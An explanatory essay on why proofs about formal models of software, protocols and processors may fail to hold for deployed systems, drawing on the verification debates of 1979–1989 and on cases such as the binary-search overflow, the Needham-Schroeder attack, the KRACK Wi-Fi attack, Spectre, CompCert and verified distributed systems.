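# Verifying a formal model versus the deployed system in AI assurance

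## What does a proof about a program prove?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system has a stated property. Testing checks a program's results only on the inputs tried, whereas a proof covers every possible input. Chip designers, aircraft manufacturers and cryptographers use formal verification where a failure would have serious consequences. It attracts people who work on AI assurance (the effort to give others good grounds for relying on an AI system) because a neural network accepts far more inputs than anyone could test.

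A proof is always about a mathematical object, but people rely on a deployed system. That system consists of the software, hardware and settings that run in service, plus the trained weights if it is a neural network. A proof transfers when the property proved of the mathematical object also holds of the deployed system, and even a valid proof may fail to transfer. Computer scientists and philosophers argued about this between 1979 and 1989, using ordinary programs as examples, and ended up closer to agreement than the tone of their exchange suggests.

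### Specifications, formal models and verifiers

Verification needs two descriptions, a specification and a formal model. The specification states precisely what the system must do and under which assumptions. The formal model is a mathematical description of the system itself, about which one can prove theorems. For binary search, the standard method for finding an entry in a sorted list, the specification might require that, given a list in ascending order and a key, the procedure return a position of the key or report that the key is absent. The formal model is the search procedure written as operations on integers and lists. Verifying the procedure means proving that the formal model satisfies the specification. Boyer and Moore's *Program Verification* describes the purpose modestly, as using mathematical techniques "to debug software and software specifications".

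In theorem proving, a person constructs the proof, usually with software that fills in routine steps and checks the rest. Alan Turing proved a small routine correct in the late 1940s. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, recalls that researchers expected from the beginning that proofs about programs would be too long and dull to check by hand, and wanted programmers to debug a machine-checkable proof instead of testing the program case by case. In model checking, a tool explores every state that the formal model can reach. It either reports that no state violates the specification or produces a run that violates it. Model checking needs less human ingenuity, but the set of states has to be small or regular enough for the tool to cover.

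A verifier of either kind is sound if every property it reports as proved is true of the object it analyses. Soundness concerns only the tool and its input, so if a formal model misrepresents the deployed system, a property that a sound verifier proves will be true of the model but may be false of the system.

Any proof about a program relies on a trusted computing base, which is everything that nobody has proved correct but that must be correct for the proof to mean what it should. It typically includes the compiler, the runtime and the hardware. Within the software, the verification boundary separates the code that machine-checked proofs cover from the code that engineers trust without them. If someone verifies a binary search but not the routine that sorts the list beforehand, the boundary lies between the two.

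### A correct proof and a broken search

The correctness argument for binary search is short. The procedure keeps two positions, low and high, and preserves one fact: if the key is in the list at all, it lies between them. It looks at the entry halfway, at position ⌊(low + high)/2⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. If that entry is smaller than the key, so is everything before it, because the list is sorted, and low can move to one past the midpoint. If the entry is larger, high moves to one before the midpoint. Each round shortens the stretch, so the search must end, either at the key or with nothing left to search. From arithmetic the argument needs only this:

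low ≤ ⌊(low + high)/2⌋ ≤ high, whenever low ≤ high.

For the integers of mathematics, which have no largest member, that is plainly true.

The computer scientist Jon Bentley published an argument of this kind in his 1986 book *Programming Pearls* and also tested the program. In *Extra, Extra* (2006), the software engineer Joshua Bloch reported that Bentley's program had the same bug as the binary search Bloch had written for Java's standard library. Bloch wrote that the Java version had been in use for about nine years before it broke somebody's program.

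The fault lies in the midpoint. Java stores these positions as 32-bit integers, which run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. A sum above the maximum wraps round: the machine in effect subtracts 2³², or 4,294,967,296. Suppose the search covers the stretch of a very long list between positions 1,500,000,000 and 1,800,000,000. Then:

1,500,000,000 + 1,800,000,000 = 3,300,000,000  
3,300,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −994,967,296  
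−994,967,296 ÷ 2 = −497,483,648

The list has no entry at a negative position, so a Java program stops with an error. Bloch notes that a C program instead continues, with unpredictable results.

The theorem is about unbounded integers and remains true of them. On those integers, the midpoint line sets a variable to the average of two others, rounded down, as Bentley described. Java's integers are bounded, so the inequality above sometimes fails for them.

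The theorem becomes usable again if we add a size limit. Suppose the list has at most 2³⁰ entries, a little over a billion. Positions start at zero, so neither low nor high can exceed 2³⁰ − 1, and their sum cannot exceed 2³¹ − 2. The largest 32-bit integer is 2³¹ − 1, so no sum wraps round. Every step on the machine then gives the same result as it would on unbounded integers, and the old proof applies line for line. No larger limit would work. With one more entry, a search for the last one ends with low and high both at 2³⁰, and their sum, 2³¹, wraps round.

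Alternatively, one can change the program so that it no longer needs the limit. Bloch offers low + (high − low)/2, which never computes the large sum. His first repair for C did compute it, and assumed that the overflowed value would wrap around to something usable. A reader, Antoine Trux, pointed out that the C standard leaves the result of such an overflow undefined, and Bloch corrected the post in 2008.

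Bloch advises testing programs as well as proving them correct, but Bentley had done both. A list of a billion entries was inconceivable on the machines of the 1980s, so his tests missed the same failure as his proof. A more faithful formal model would have done better than either. If the model had used 8-bit integers, with a maximum of 127, that wrapped on overflow, a model checker would have found the failure in a list of 65 entries. With unbounded integers, it would not have found the failure at any list length.

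### From intention to environment

The overflow occurred at one point in a longer chain. Someone has an intention and writes a specification for it. The chain continues with a formal model, source code that is supposed to match the model, machine code compiled from the source, hardware that executes the machine code, and an environment that supplies the inputs and receives the results. Each item in the chain has to agree with the next.

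| Link | What has to agree | How binary search can fail there |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and specification | The specification asks for what the user wants | The user wants the first of several equal entries; the specification accepts any of them |
| Specification and formal model | The modelled procedure satisfies the specification | The procedure skips an entry when it moves low or high |
| Formal model and source code | Operations in the code behave as the model describes | The model has unbounded integers, the code 32-bit ones |
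| Source code and machine code | The compiler preserves the program's meaning | The compiler translates a comparison wrongly |
| Machine code and hardware | The processor follows its manual | A memory fault changes the value of high |
| Hardware and environment | The surroundings meet the stated assumptions | Another program supplies an unsorted list |

A proof like Bentley's covers only the link between specification and formal model. Further proofs can model the source language exactly, including overflow. As McCarthy points out, one can also prove a compiler correct, or prove that a hardware design matches the instruction manual. Each of these extends the verification boundary and removes something from the trusted computing base. The work is laborious, and Myreen (2008) observed in *Formal verification of machine-code programs* that few approaches to verification dealt with realistically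 modelled machine code.

The two ends of the chain differ from the rest because intentions, processors and airports are not mathematical objects. We can describe them mathematically, but then we have to ask again whether the description fits, which is the question the debate was about.

### Can anyone prove a running machine correct?

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, called programming "an exact science" because one could in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. Rapaport's *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012) collects the relevant passages, which also include Hoare's conditions. The deduction held "in any given environment", and even once program, compiler and hardware had all been proved correct, confidence in the results would still depend on "the reliability of the electronics". Much of the later dispute was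 about a version of Hoare's view that left out these conditions.

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued against program verification by comparing it with mathematics. They argued that publishing a proof does not settle a theorem. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, generalise it and use the result. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought nobody would do this for a program verification, which consists of pages of shallow formulas, so there would be no good reason to believe one. They predicted that an automatic verifier, if one ever existed, would never return "VERIFIED" for a real program.

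That part of their case is weaker now. A machine can check a proof that no person would care to read. McCarthy's answer to the worry about who checks the checker was that it is a single program with many users, and so worth unusual care. Mahony's *A realistic view of formal verification* (2022), part of a discussion among safety engineers, lists several large projects to extend assurance "down to the silicon", including CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof.

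Another objection from De Millo and colleagues has held up much better. The requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so getting from one to the other must involve an informal step, which no proof checker can perform. They also imagined a programmer who does receive the verdict "VERIFIED". He knows that the program is formally correct, but not within what limits it will work or what happens beyond them. Binary search was already an example, with a limit at 2³⁰ entries that its author did not know about.

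A correspondent with ten years' experience of statistical software wrote in support that he could not recall one occasion when a correctness proof would have been useful. His *Letter to the Editor* (1979) divided software errors into implementation bugs and specification errors.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, based his argument on errors in how a model represents the world. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) opens with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. The officers on duty judged an attack unlikely, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time.

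Smith saw no reason to believe that a correctness proof would have prevented the alarm. Designers write both the program and its specification from a model of the world, and a proof shows only that the two are compatible. If the model omits the moon, the program and the specification both omit it too. In Smith's example, a program must split a number C into factors A and B, and the specification is A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which is useless even though the proof still holds. Ruling out 1 as a factor still allows −1 and −14. He proposed that computer scientists replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". He thought simulation doesn't solve the problem either, because it relies on the same model. He did grant that attempting a proof often reveals bugs, because it forces people to state their assumptions.

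Thule was a harder case than Bentley's because no manual lists everything that can reflect a radar beam. The rules of Java arithmetic, by contrast, are written down, and anyone who consulted them could have put them into the formal model.

### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer went further than Smith. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, held that a completely reliable, generally applicable method for guaranteeing program performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". The argument goes roughly as follows:

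1. Program verification aims to guarantee, by mathematical means, how a program will perform.
2. Mathematical proof gives certainty only about abstract objects. An algorithm is one.
3. A program that a machine can execute is part of a physical system of causes and effects. People can know how such a system behaves only from experience, and experience never gives certainty.
4. So no proof can guarantee how a program will perform.
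5. The pursuit of such guarantees therefore has little to gain, and it can do harm if people believe in them.

On this view, the phrase "program verification" is ambiguous because "program" can mean either a text with a mathematical meaning or the thing that runs. Verifiers prove results about the text and then claim them for the machine.

Ten researchers replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989), that called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Their substantive objection was to step 1. They wrote that nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about execution on hardware, and that plenty of technical papers carefully stated the limits of verification. Fetzer answered that he was attacking a position he had found in Hoare and in Edsger Dijkstra, another founder of the field. He also denied having called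 verification useless. He used "absolute verification" to mean conclusive verification, which does not apply to physical systems, and "relative verification" to mean the inconclusive kind that does. He objected to pursuing relative verification in the belief that it was absolute.

Other critics targeted the gap between steps 2 and 3. The logician Jon Barwise reviewed their letters for the American Mathematical Society in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989). According to his review, William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young conceded that a physical logic gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but thought the difference too small to matter. They saw verification as a physical science, which aims at highly accurate predictions. John Dobson and Brian Randell argued that verifiers had oversold their work and that Fetzer had confused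 the reasons why a program works with the reasons for believing that it will. A proof is a reason for believing that a program will work, because it is evidence that certain kinds of error are absent.

The claim that nobody can verify a running program also faces a purely logical objection. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, points out that every program, including a running one, satisfies a specification that is logically equivalent to "true", and the proof takes one step. The unqualified claim is therefore false. But such a specification excludes no behaviour, so the objection doesn't help anyone who wants a program to do something in particular.

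### The conditional that both sides accepted

Barwise thought that verifiers, like many mathematicians, tended to commit what he called the Fallacy of Identification, the failure to distinguish a mathematical model from the thing it models. It is natural to treat the two as one while working on a proof, but afterwards one has to ask how well the model fits. Program verification is like any other applied mathematics in this respect. Engineers rely on a satellite's predicted orbit even though nobody can prove mathematically that the satellite will follow it.

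A proof about a program establishes a conditional statement. For binary search, the statement might be that if the compiler is correct, the processor behaves as its manual describes, and the list is in order and has at most 2³⁰ entries, then the search returns the right answer. Mathematics can prove this whole statement, but as Barwise notes, it usually cannot prove that the conditions hold.

The assumptions need different kinds of evidence. One line of code can check the length of the list. Checking that the list is sorted takes longer than the search itself, so in practice the search relies on whoever supplies the list to sort it. A compiler may have its own proof of correctness. The evidence for the processor is testing and long experience. Even if a chip's design is fully verified, the manufactured chip may not match it, which Mahony considers a subtler threat than the usual worry about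 models.

By 1990, Fetzer and his opponents agreed that a proof about a physical system is conditional on empirical assumptions. During a hostile newsgroup exchange that year (Fetzer and Martin 1990), Fetzer wrote that he had "consistently maintained" that verification can exist as a branch of applied mathematics, and cited his 1988 article as evidence. McCarthy and Barwise, who rejected his pessimism, described verification in the same words. The two sides still disagreed about how much such a proof is worth. Fetzer's step 5 does not follow from the conditional alone, because it also depends on how good the evidence for the assumptions is.

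Barwise thought there was good evidence that mathematical models of computers are accurate, but poor evidence for models of their surroundings. People design computers and know in detail how they work, so the models of them are "in above average shape". Many bugs in released programs come from situations and uses that the designers never anticipated, and a human user is far harder to model than a machine.

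McCarthy's example was a program that clears aircraft to land. One can specify its outputs, for example that it must not clear a plane until the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets that specification is a purely mathematical question. One can also specify that the planes land safely, but proving this requires assumptions about the sensors, the radio link, the pilots' obedience, the condition of the aircraft and the absence of any plane not using the system. McCarthy wrote that, given a mathematical theory of all these, one can also prove that the planes land safely, relative to that theory.

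## What happens when the formal model leaves something out?

A theory of aircraft landings can be right about everything it covers and still omit something that makes planes crash. Such omissions are easiest to study in computer security, because attackers look for behaviour that designers left out of their models. Three well-documented cases involve an identity check between two computers, Wi-Fi encryption and computer processors.

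### A dishonest participant

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol (a fixed sequence of messages) that lets two users of a network, Alice and Bob, confirm each other's identity. It uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message for Bob but only Bob can decrypt it. If Alice and Bob already have each other's public keys, the protocol takes three messages.

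| Message | Sender and receiver | Contents | Who can decrypt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice to Bob | x and Alice's name | Bob |
| 2 | Bob to Alice | x and y | Alice |
| 3 | Alice to Bob | y | Bob |

The numbers x and y are nonces, random numbers that Alice and Bob each make up for a single run. Only Bob can read x in message 1, so when x comes back in message 2, Alice concludes that she is talking to Bob. Bob draws the same conclusion about Alice when y comes back in message 3.

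In *A Logic of Authentication* (1989), Burrows, Abadi and Needham gave rules for deriving what each participant is entitled to believe after each message. For example, if only Alice and Bob know a key, Alice may attribute to Bob any message encrypted with it that she did not send herself. Before applying the rules, the analyst rewrites each message as a statement. Message 3 contains only y, but in the rewritten version Alice states that x is a secret she shares with Bob. In the 1990 journal version, they defended such additions by arguing that participants would not send the messages unless they held those beliefs. From the rewritten messages they derived, among other results, that Bob comes to believe that Alice regards x as their shared secret. The only weakness they noted was in how participants obtain public keys. Their analysis allowed for hostile intruders but made "no attempt to deal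 with the authentication of an untrustworthy principal" (participant).

Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, considered a legitimate user, here called Ivan, who cheats. Alice opens an ordinary session with Ivan and sends him a value x. Ivan encrypts x for Bob and sends it to him in Alice's name. Bob answers with x and a value y, encrypted for Alice. Ivan can't read this answer, but he can forward it to Alice. It has the form she expects from Ivan, so she decrypts it and sends y back, encrypted for Ivan, who passes y to Bob. Bob now believes that he is talking to Alice. If Bob is a bank, Lowe notes, Ivan can then request a transfer from Alice's account to his own.

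Nobody broke the encryption, and Alice followed the protocol. But the statement the analysts had read into message 3 was false, because Alice was confirming a session with Ivan when she sent it and had no belief about Bob.

The following year Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, called the 1989 analysis "an incorrect proof". That seems too harsh, because the derivation follows the rules of the logic from stated assumptions. One of them is that x is a secret between Alice and Bob, but in the attack Alice herself gives x to Ivan. The analysis holds for a network on which Alice opens sessions only with honest users, but it is wrong for an open network.

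Lowe's repair adds Bob's name to message 2. Alice expects Ivan's name there, so she rejects the forwarded reply. To check the repair, Lowe built a model in which the intruder can take part in normal sessions as a full user of the network, intercept and replay messages, decrypt anything encrypted with his own key, and send whatever he can build from what he has learned. He used the model checker FDR to explore a small system in which Alice and Bob can each complete one run. FDR confirmed that the original protocol correctly identifies Bob to Alice, but it found the attack when checking whether the protocol correctly identifies Alice to Bob. It found no attack on the repaired protocol. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one.

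Lowe states that this proof is also limited, because he assumed that an intruder cannot cut an encrypted message into usable pieces. Cipher block chaining, a common way of encrypting long messages, can let an intruder do this, and the proof does not cover that case.

Protocol analysts deliberately assume that encryption is perfect. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, explains that no protocol could be secure otherwise, and that analysts are looking for attacks that bypass the encryption. The assumption turned out to be harmless for the repaired protocol, which Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008), in *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, proved secure with a realistic account of the cryptography. But the same assumption helped to hide an attack on Wi-Fi.

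### A key installed twice

WPA2, the protocol that secured nearly all protected Wi-Fi networks in 2017, has two main parts, a four-message handshake and an encryption scheme. In the handshake, an access point and a client, such as a phone, derive a fresh key from a secret they already share, often the network password. The encryption scheme then uses that key to protect the data.

Researchers had proved both the handshake and the encryption scheme secure. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) showed that the handshake authenticates both sides and keeps the key secret. *The Security Proof of a 4-Way Handshake Protocol in IEEE 802.11i* reached a similar conclusion in a different formal framework. The separate proof for the encryption scheme assumed that the sender never uses the same nonce twice with one key. The nonces are packet numbers,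 which start at zero when the client installs the key and go up by one with every packet.

The condition matters because of how the scheme encrypts. It turns the key and the packet number into a string of bits, s, and combines s with the message by exclusive or (⊕), an operation that cancels out when applied twice. If messages m₁ and m₂ go out under the same key and number, s is the same for both, and an eavesdropper can remove it:

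(m₁ ⊕ s) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ s) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

Anyone who knows or guesses m₁ can then read m₂ without the key.

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed how to force such a repetition. The client installs the key when message 3 of the handshake arrives, and confirms with message 4. If message 4 is lost, the access point resends message 3, and the client installs the same key again and resets its packet number to zero. An attacker positioned between the two only has to block message 4. Radio noise can have the same effect without an attacker.

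The main properties proved in 2005 still held, since the key remained secret and nobody could impersonate either side during the handshake. But the proof did not model when a client installs a key. In *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way Handshake Attacks and Analysis of Security Properties*, Singh, Moreira-Sanchez and colleagues ask of such attacks whether the implementation violates a required property or the required properties are insufficient. In this case the properties were insufficient, because devices that followed the standard were vulnerable and data could be exposed even though the key stayed secret.

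Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, identified three simplifications in the model that He and colleagues used, and any one of them would have hidden the original attack:

- The model did not explicitly include the properties of the encryption layer.
- It left out every counter except one belonging to the group key, which protects broadcasts.
- It treated each handshake as a straight line from first message to last, with no step back when message 3 arrives again.

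He and colleagues also stated that the group-key counter only increases. This is false for devices that comply with the standard, so the model was inaccurate on that point as well as incomplete.

The first repairs failed too. Vanhoef and Piessens had given only informal arguments for their suggested countermeasures, and IEEE, which publishes the standard, adopted a slightly different one. In *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) bypassed the official fix by combining two features. They let the client install a new group key, then used messages from a power-saving mode to make it reinstall the old one. They found preventing reinstallation harder than expected and called for formal modelling of the standard.

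Cremers and colleagues built a model that includes key installation, repeated messages, the power-saving mode and any number of simultaneous sessions. The model does not assume perfect encryption. Instead, an attacker who collects two different messages encrypted with the same key and nonce immediately learns the key. This is the worst case, so a proof against such an attacker also covers weaker ones.

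Their model exhibits the reinstallation attacks when it is unpatched. They proved that, with two patches, the keys stay secret and each side's record of the handshake matches the other's. One patch stops a client from resetting the nonce of a key already in use, and the other makes it delete the group key before going to sleep. The analysis needed about 70 lemmas, most of which Tamarin, an automated prover, handled without help. The model leaves out side channels (leaks through physical effects such as timing) and manufacturers' mistakes, such as chips that kept transmitting after a client had disconnected.

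### Reads that the program never makes

Proofs about programs usually rely on a model of the processor taken from its manual. The model describes registers, memory and the effect of each instruction, but it typically omits the clock and the caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. This omission doesn't invalidate most theorems, because a cache is supposed to change how long a program takes, not what it computes.

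Cryptographers have known since the 1990s that a program's running time can reveal a secret key. They responded with constant-time code, in which no branch or memory address depends on a secret, and others built tools to prove that a program has this property. The models behind these tools recorded branches and addresses, which covers many leaks through the cache, but in these models, instructions ran strictly in program order.

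In speculative execution, which real processors often use, a processor waiting for a slow comparison predicts the outcome and carries on, then discards the results if the prediction was wrong. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Horn and colleagues, 2018) showed that the discarded work leaves traces. Suppose a program checks that a position i lies within a list before reading the entry there, and then uses that entry to choose a place in a second table. An attacker supplies an i beyond the end of the list. The processor wrongly predicts that the check will succeed, reads the value at that position, and fetches the corresponding part of the table. It soon discards both results, but that part of the table is still in the cache. By timing later reads, the attacker can work out which part it was, and so learn something about the value.

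A verifier using the manual's model can prove that this program never reads past the end of its list. This is true in the manual's terms, since registers and memory end up exactly as predicted. Barwise judged in 1989 that models of computers were better than models of their surroundings. His judgment was fair for what processors compute, but much less so for what an observer can learn during the computation.

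Adding every detail of a particular chip's cache and predictor to each program proof would be hopeless, and manufacturers keep many of those details secret. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2021), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, proposed dividing the work. For a program p started in state s, a contract C(p, s) lists what the processor may reveal, for example every address it reads, including reads it makes after a wrong prediction. Let H(p, s) be what an attacker can actually observe on the hardware. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program and every pair of starting states:

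C(p, s) = C(p, s′) implies H(p, s) = H(p, s′)

The programmer has to prove that C(p, s) = C(p, s′) whenever s and s′ differ only in their secrets, and this proof doesn't involve the cache. That equality implies that H(p, s) = H(p, s′), so the attacker observes the same thing whatever the secrets are.

The choice of contract determines whether processor designers or programmers do more of the work. If C lists only the branches and addresses that occur in program order, the older constant-time proofs are enough, but an ordinary speculating processor violates the contract. If C also lists what happens after wrong predictions, more processors comply, but programmers have to protect secrets even on paths that run only because of a wrong prediction.

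### Could anyone have found the omissions first?

The missing features were all documented. Burrows and colleagues excluded untrustworthy participants from their scope six years before Lowe's attack. The Wi-Fi standard provides for repeated messages, and textbooks explained speculative execution long before 2018. But for years, nobody publicly connected these features with the properties they affected.

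One remedy is to restore the things a model explicitly excludes, one at a time. Lowe did this with the dishonest participant, and he reports that FDR typically completed checks of this kind in less than two minutes. This only helps with exclusions that somebody has written down.

Gaps between components are harder to find. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green observed that researchers had examined the Wi-Fi handshake and the encryption scheme separately, but apparently never together. He thought this was because the combined analysis is so difficult. One reader of the post objected that it would easily have been done if the standards body had required a proof. When Cremers and colleagues eventually did the analysis, it took about twelve person-months, much of it spent understanding the standard. The work was therefore not easy, but it was feasible and took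 little effort compared with patching the world's Wi-Fi devices.

Vanhoef found the flaw partly by chance. While finishing another paper, he reread code from the OpenBSD operating system, noticed the call that installs the key, and wondered what would happen if it ran twice.

Running the real system and comparing it with the model can make such discoveries less dependent on luck. *Revizor* (Oleksenko and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that does this for processor contracts. The tool generates short random programs, runs each on a real chip from different starting states, and looks for pairs of runs that the contract treats as identical but that leave different traces in the cache. On Intel processors it rediscovered Spectre and found several previously unknown variants. It needs no description of the mechanism behind a leak, but it misses any leak that its measurements don't pick up,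 such as one through power consumption. It also needs a system that the tester can restart from a chosen state as often as necessary. Smith's radar operators could not do this with the sky, and testers would have the same problem with most surroundings in which an AI system acts.

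## Where do faults appear in software that has been proved correct?

Since 2011, several people have looked for faults in verified software by running it on unusual inputs, much as Revizor does with processors. They recorded where each fault was, which allows a comparison between the proved and unproved parts.

### Proved and unproved parts of a compiler

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing the verified C compiler CompCert and ten other compilers.

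Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each print a number computed from their variables. The team compiled each program with several compilers and compared the numbers. If one compiler's version printed a different number, that compiler was almost certainly at fault. This works only if the C standard gives every test program exactly one meaning, so Csmith has to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour. One of these is the integer overflow that spoiled Bloch's first repair to binary search.

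The team reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. In CompCert, six wrong-code bugs were in the front end, the first stage of translation, which the proof did not cover. One of them affected this comparison:

−1 <= (1 && x)

The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the result should be 1. CompCert's code returned 0 because it compared the numbers as unsigned integers, which turned −1 into a very large positive number.

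Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has a 16-bit field for a number, but the model set no limit on the number's size, so CompCert could emit an instruction containing −44,432, which does not fit. The proof relied on this incorrect description of the hardware. The assembler, which processes CompCert's output, rejected the instruction, so no faulty program was produced.

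CompCert's developers had proved the correctness of its middle end, the stage that rewrites programs to make them faster, and Csmith found no bugs there in about six years of processor time. In the two main open-source compilers, the middle end accounted for 49 of the 79 bugs the team reported in GCC and 75 of the 202 in LLVM. After the reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to part of the front end. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors.

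CompCert supports less of C than GCC does, but its simplicity, as opposed to its proof, probably doesn't explain its clean result. Yang and colleagues found TCC, a much simpler compiler with hardly any optimisation, far buggier than GCC. The limited test coverage is a better reason for caution, because Csmith's programs contain no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the result doesn't extend to those.

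### Where proved code meets the operating system

A compiler reads and writes files, but a distributed system, in which several servers keep copies of the same data, also has to cope with crashes and unreliable networks. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes of such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each one, a thin layer of mostly unproved code called the shim connects the verified protocol to the operating system.

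The team spent more than eight months on the search. They read the code and documentation, checked whether bugs found in one system also existed in the others, and built a tool that duplicates and reorders network messages and makes system calls fail. They found 16 bugs: 11 in the shim layers, three in the verification tools and two in specifications. They found none in the verified protocols, although they looked specifically for protocol bugs.

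A Chapar bug shows how a shim can undo a valid proof. Chapar aims at causal consistency, which means that nobody should see an effect without also being able to see its cause. Suppose three clients use three different servers:

1. Client A stores the value "NA" under the name *key*, then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under the name *key-effect*.
3. The network delivers A's first update, "NA", to C's server a second time.
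4. Client C reads *key-effect* and gets "Reply", then reads *key* and gets "NA".

C now sees the reply but not the request it answers. Before applying an update, a Chapar server checks that it has already applied every update that this one depends on. An old update passes that check, so the server applied "NA" again and overwrote "Request". The algorithm's designers assumed a reliable network, but the shim sends its messages by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose, repeat and reorder them.

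Chapar's developers confirmed the bug but added that causal consistency holds if the network has the properties stated in their formal model. This is the kind of conditional that Barwise described. They suggested several repairs, including abandoning UDP and adding acknowledgements.

Nine of the 11 shim bugs made a server crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs. One of Verdi's shim bugs is hard to classify. The leading server ran out of stack memory and crashed when a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. The crash happened in a function that the proof assistant Coq had generated from verified code, and the proof covered the function's result but not its memory use. Fonseca and colleagues assign this bug to the shim's runtime, though a user could fairly call it a fault in verified code.

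For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, ZooKeeper, etcd, Cassandra and LogCabin. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because these systems have many more features and users than the verified prototypes. But 390 of the 555 bugs were in storage and management tools, which shows how little of a working system a protocol proof covers.

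A more recent test found a similar pattern in lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original data. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes how a blogger set an AI agent, Claude, to attack the library in April 2026. The blogger first deleted the theorems and documentation, in case knowing about the proofs made Claude give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed in altered inputs and watch for failures, for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 runs, they found no memory faults in the verified code.

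They did find two faults elsewhere. The part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything, takes a size from the file and requests that much memory without checking it. A 156-byte file that claims to contain several exabytes therefore crashes the program. The other fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code, written in C++, that every Lean program needs. To hold n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps round:

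(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 − 2⁶⁴ = 23

The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then lets the program read far more than that into them. This is the same kind of mistake as Bentley's, but it is in code that Lean users must trust no matter what they prove about their own programs.

The absence of memory faults is limited evidence for the proofs, because Lean's design already prevents most such faults and the unproved archive reader had none either. The round-trip theorem is about whether data survives, not memory safety, and two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. Lean-zip's other proofs, about components such as its Huffman coding and checksums, have to exclude such cases.

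### Wrong specifications and unchecked proofs

IronFleet's specification had a similar weakness. It did not require a server to carry out each request exactly once, although the server did so by filtering out duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the filter, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not regard it as a bug, but they added a comment to make it explicit. Anyone building a payment service on the library would need to know about the omission. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification for zero-knowledge proofs, includes the theorem statements themselves in the trusted computing base, because a checker will accept a proof of a misstated theorem.

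A 2026 dispute over libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, centred on specifications. In *Verification Theatre*, Nadim Kobeissi (2026), who runs the cryptographic code auditing firm Symbolic Software, reported thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine of the vulnerabilities were in unverified code and four were in specifications and proofs. The paper refers to Cryspen as "CE Labs".

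The nine faults were mostly ordinary programming mistakes, some of them serious. A message counter in hpke-rs could wrap round to zero, causing the library to reuse nonces, as in the attack on Wi-Fi. An error in byte order caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) describes a safety check that could never fail. A program verifying a signature under ML-DSA, a standard designed to resist quantum computers, should reject values of 130,994 or more. A mistakenly doubled constant raised the limit to 262,066, but the signature format cannot represent anything above 131,072. As a result, libcrux accepted signatures that other implementations would reject.

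The other four concerned ML-DSA and ML-KEM, a companion standard for agreeing on secret keys:

| Subject | What the specification or proof stated | What it should have stated |
|---|---|---|
| Decompression in ML-KEM | Add 1,664 before dividing by 2ᵈ | Add 2ᵈ⁻¹ before dividing |
| Encryption in ML-KEM | Add a transformed polynomial to untransformed ones | Reverse the transformation first |
| Reading 12-bit numbers in ML-KEM | Every result fits in 1 bit | Every result fits in 12 bits |
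| Multiplication of x and y in ML-DSA | x × x | x × y |

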